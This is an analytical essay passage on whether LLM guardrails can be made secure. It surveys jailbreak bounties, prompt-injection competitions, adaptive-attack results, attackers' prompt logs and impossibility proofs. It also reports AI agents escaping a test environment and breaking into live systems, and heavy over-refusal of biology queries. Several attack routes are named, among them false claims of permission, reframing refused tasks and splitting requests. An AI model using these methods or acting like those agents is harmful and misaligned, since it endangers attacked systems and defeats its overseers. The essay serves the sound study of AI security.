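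Human attackers tested Fable 5 itself for less time than the publicity implied. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported Anthropic's statement that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. That figure matches a public bounty on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, in which people made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. A private contest on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that participants could not automate their attacks through its API or rewind a conversation after a block.

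Testers at UK AISI got further. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, an extended version sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it did not work reliably for long attacks. These times are not comparable to the seven hours for biology, because the institute was adapting its methods to a new kind of task, and it warned against such comparisons. Anthropic could still say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because it reserved the term for a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

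Members of the public soon jailbroke the model too. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department.

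The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Journalists quoted by the blogger Tsai (2026) reported that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and US officials had prompted the government to act.

Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor, already known flaws.

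Anthropic had the stronger argument about how dangerous the bypass was. It later tested eight models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers presented the work as ordinary bug-fixing after Fable 5 refused to look for security problems, which makes the bypass sound even more minor. Sacks's complaint was about Anthropic's conduct, and it doesn't show that the bypass gave attackers anything new.

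The bypass is still awkward for Anthropic, because the user got help with a refused task by describing it differently, as Marcus would have predicted. But finding a flaw and repairing it are largely the same work, so even a filter with perfect understanding would have had trouble allowing one and blocking the other.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that making any AI model fully robust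 to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". Marcus made the same claim about full robustness, but without the "probably".

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic gained some of this robustness by setting its classifiers to block a margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5 it made this margin much wider than in any earlier release. At launch the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 2025 classifiers had refused one request in 2,000, but they covered fewer subjects, and a session can contain many requests, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

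After the return in July, the new classifier flagged more of programmers' routine coding and debugging. Biologists had faced heavier restrictions from the start. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it did not yet have a filter that could separate out the dangerous ones. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their lab results, but Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology research.

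### A filter does not make the model understand

Marcus could accept all of these results and reply that a filter around Claude does not improve Claude's understanding. That would defend his 2023 claim about safety training, but not his claim that things were not getting better. He had illustrated the second claim with what people could get Claude to do, and the filters made that harder.

Marcus might add that the classifiers are superficial too, because they are language models trained on examples. There is a little evidence against this, though it is one firm's impression and doesn't settle what the classifiers have learned. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware out of a model behind safeguards like Fable 5's. According to Anthropic, the firm found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation as the pieces accumulated,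 as well as to risky keywords.

Marcus's complaint that guardrails lack understanding fits the false positives better than the jailbreaks. In 2024 he criticized guardrails for refusing sensible requests because they lacked common sense, and two years later Anthropic could protect its best public model only by refusing nearly everyone who asked about biology. Better classifiers have already eliminated many of these unnecessary refusals. Some would remain even if the filter understood biology perfectly, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question.

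## Where guardrails stayed weak, and whether they must

Anthropic's classifiers guard against users who want dangerous answers. An *agent*, an LLM that can use tools such as email or a web browser, also has to withstand prompt injection, in which strangers put instructions in the text it reads. Marcus's prediction that new attacks will always follow has held up best for agents.

### Agents under attack

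In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI held what was then the largest public competition for attacking agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models doing 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and this happened with every model. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks addressed directly to the agent.

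In the competition, a model's robustness also had little relation to its capability, and newer models showed only limited progress. This is the best evidence for Marcus's June 2025 claim that things were not getting better, at least for agents.

Gray Swan then ran a competition on prompt injection alone, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers again succeeded against every model, although they did so against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 27.1%, because the scenarios and counting method had changed, and most attacks now also had to leave no trace in the agent's reply.

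Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they add that even a 0.5% success rate is a real risk, because an agent may process thousands of outside documents a day.

The success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant until the end, as one would expect if Marcus is right that attackers never run out of new attacks. This is weaker support than it looks, because the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could keep succeeding with small variations on one idea.

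### Old attacks fail, adapted ones work

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Attackers who revise their attacks do much better, as Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 by defeating twelve published defences.

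*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested each of seven web-browsing agents against 1,024 attacks as originally written, and then against an attacker that revised them, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table gives attack success rates for four of the agents. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something in an application rather than corrupt the agent's answer.

| Agent's model | Original attack | Adapted attack | Adapted, changing an application |
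|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 has the best score in the first column, which covers fixed attacks, but its failure rate in the second is more than twice Sonnet 5's, so a buyer who compared only the first column would pick the wrong model.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger automated attacker and gave it up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. When the attacker ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust defender was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in ten, while Gemini 3.6 Flash and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) did so in one each.

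Newer Gemini models resisted the same attacker much better than older ones, but better models also make better attackers. When the attacker ran on weaker Gemini models, it never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. When it ran on Argon, it succeeded in 13 scenarios. A defence that looks solid one year may therefore fail the next, even if no one has weakened it.

The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google puts around its models, and the attacker only had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so recognizing harm could not help a model resist. In a smaller test with Google's defences switched on, a version of the attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

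Progress has also been uneven. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested a range of models, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was lower for GPT-5.4 (12.6%) than for GPT-5 (26.3%), but the small GPT-5-Nano had a lower rate than both (8.4%).

Marcus and Hamiel's warning that prompt injection has too many variations to patch has held up so far. But this does not mean that every product built on an LLM must be insecure, because a developer can limit what an agent is able to do after an injection succeeds. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak a file by email, even if an attacker controls its instructions. Dziemian's and Kurakin's teams both recommend such defences around the model, as Marcus and Hamiel did. These limits also make the agent less useful.

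### What real attackers left behind

Contestants try hard because there is prize money, but criminals often had an easier time, judging by the prompt logs that some of them left on machines. In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, described a large collection of these logs. Most of the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the models complied. Talos found no sophisticated disguises.

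Guardrails that did react often did so too late or to little effect. One novice, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs, was developing a tool for knocking websites offline. The model produced repeated objections once the purpose became obvious, but it had already supplied the basic tool. Another attacker argued at length with a model that refused to probe an app for weaknesses, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. "Don't trust model guardrails", Nick Biasini of Cisco concluded in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

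That is sound advice for a company protecting its network, but the logs can't show how often guardrails fail. They come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and people who gave up after a refusal would leave little to find. Some models did repeatedly respond with demands for proof of authorization. Hacking is also a hard case for any guardrail, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. Still, the logs are a useful corrective to the bounty results, because the attackers in them mostly faced guardrails much weaker than Anthropic's best filters, which may take experts many hours to beat.

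### Models that anyone can download

Anyone with their own copy of a model can remove its guardrails. They can run the model without a filter, since the filter is a separate program. Safety training is part of the model, but they can undo it by retraining, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2 in six steps.

Marcus's "never" is true of open-weight models if "secure" means that whoever holds the model can't misuse it. But this has little to do with LLMs, because people who fully control a piece of software can usually remove its restrictions. Even a system that really understood harm could be tampered with in the same way if its owner could rewrite it.

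Open-weight models also limit what guardrails on closed models can achieve, because an attacker who is refused can switch to an open-weight model, as the one in the Talos logs did. A closed model's guardrails therefore mainly protect against misuse of capabilities that the best open-weight models lack.

### What the impossibility proofs prove

Marcus argued from experience that LLMs will never be secure. Others have tried to prove something similar, and their proofs depend heavily on their assumptions.

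Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the bad source, P₊ is the good one, and α is the weight of the bad one before anybody has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then shifts the weights, because the model's continuation depends on which source the text so far resembles. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad source after a prompt s are

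α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Each sentence typical of the bad source raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. The sources therefore become equally likely after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, at the low end of Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama models, that takes about four sentences. If training makes the bad source another billion times rarer, it takes about eight.

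According to the theorem, if α is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋. The result is specific to language models, or at least to systems that continue text in this probabilistic way. In an experiment on Llama 2, the shift towards disagreeable answers took about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the model contains a source that stays bad *whatever the prompt*. An LLM gives every harmful sentence some tiny probability, but that alone doesn't mean it contains such a source. A model that reliably returned to good behaviour after any text would not contain one, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. As far as the tests show, nobody has trained such a model, but the theorem doesn't prove that it's impossible. The theorem also doesn't cover filters outside the model, and a limit on prompt length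 could in principle block the attack.

*LLM Censorship*, by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), is about filters. They start from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly judge the behaviour of every possible program. A filter therefore can't be right about all code. They acknowledge that this strictly holds only for idealized computers with unlimited memory.

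Their next argument applies to real machines. If the user and the model share a code that the filter can't decode, the filter can't distinguish a harmless answer from an encoded harmful one. The argument assumes that the model can apply the code accurately and that the filter checks only the answer, so it does not strictly cover a filter that also checks the request, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier.

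The argument with the most practical force is that users can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Each function in ransomware also has innocent uses, so a user could ask for the functions in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that judges each conversation by itself would find nothing to block. Talos found a hacking toolkit that divided its campaigns this way among many agents, none of which received the overall aim. Talos saw little or no sign that any guardrail had reacted.

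This problem would affect any filter and any assistant, including a human one. A locksmith, a van-hire firm and a relative with a floor plan could all help the same burglar without suspecting anything. But the attacker has to know how to divide up the job and reassemble the results, and the smaller the pieces, the more the attacker must already know. At the extreme, a model that will output any letter of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what to spell. Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating this as an ordinary computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, which could catch some misuse that isn't visible in a single conversation.

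Ball and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They proved that filtering prompts and filtering answers both face severe computational barriers under standard cryptographic assumptions. These assumptions are, roughly, that some puzzles require more computation than any practical program can do. The result would apply equally to systems other than LLMs. It shows that there are cases a filter can't handle, but not how often an attacker will find one in a given product. It concerns filters that can't see inside the model, so its main assumption doesn't hold for filters that read the model's internal state, as Anthropic's newer ones do.

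Ball and colleagues infer that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. Marcus would probably agree, since he has said that guardrails need common sense. But this is a reason to build better judgement into the model, and it doesn't settle whether an LLM could have such judgement.

The proofs make it very unlikely that anyone will build a perfect guardrail for a generally useful system, as opposed to one that blocks every request. They don't establish how long an attack would take. Microsoft's red team argued in a January 2025 paper that defenders can still make attacks harder. For most purposes, it is more useful to consider how hard a guardrail is to break than whether it can be broken, because people rely every day on locks that a skilled burglar could open.

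### Would a different kind of AI be safer?

Marcus has long favoured *neural-symbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, as an alternative to LLMs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such a system in June 2026, during the dispute over Fable 5. In the design, as described in his *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, an LLM first writes its answer into a quarantine. Several independent checkers then translate the answer into a formal description of what it would enable someone to do. If the answer is a program, they may also run it in isolation. Any checker can raise an alarm, but none can clear an answer just by finding nothing wrong. A logical reasoning system then weighs the results and evidence about who is asking.

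Goertzel's design handles the Fable 5 problem more neatly than a plain refusal. It could release the fix for a software flaw but withhold the steps for exploiting it, and it could require proof that the user owns the code. That would help against people who falsely claim permission, because the proof comes from outside the conversation. But a company could require the same proof before letting someone use an ordinary LLM, so the benefit doesn't depend on the new architecture.

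Goertzel does not promise the guarantee that Marcus finds lacking in LLMs. He writes that "There's no 100% guarantee" of capturing what an answer is really for, and that one can only reduce the risk. His design also separates generating from judging, which Ball and colleagues warn about. To get round this, he would treat anything the checkers can't analyse as dangerous, which is safer but would produce more false positives. He gives no attack success rates, so we can't yet tell whether the design would do better than Anthropic's classifiers. He accepts that anyone could run an open-weight model without the checkers, and that no architecture makes the problem easy for engineered pathogens.

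### The call for a recall

On 10 October 2026, Marcus called for AI agents with open-ended internet access to be taken off the market. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he compared them to a car with defective brakes. He was reacting to news of a serious incident caused by Anthropic's agents, after similar ones at OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of such incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm.

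Marcus was worried about agents that do harm unprompted by an attacker, so this argument does not rest on jailbreaks, which require one. The best-known case involved the AI company Hugging Face. According to Cisco Talos, OpenAI's models were taking part in an authorized evaluation with relaxed safeguards when they escaped their test environment and broke into live systems to reach their objective. Because nobody tricked the models into this, even a perfect defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection would not have prevented it, and the failure of such defences is not evidence that it will happen again.

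Marcus thinks these failures share a cause. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (24 November 2026), he wrote that models lack the common sense to refrain from harm, much as he had said of guardrails in 2024. That may be so, but an agent could also understand that breaking into a system is wrong and do it anyway because its training rewarded finishing the task. His recall post leaves more room for a solution than his "never" of April 2024, because it called for withdrawing agents only "Until they can be fixed".
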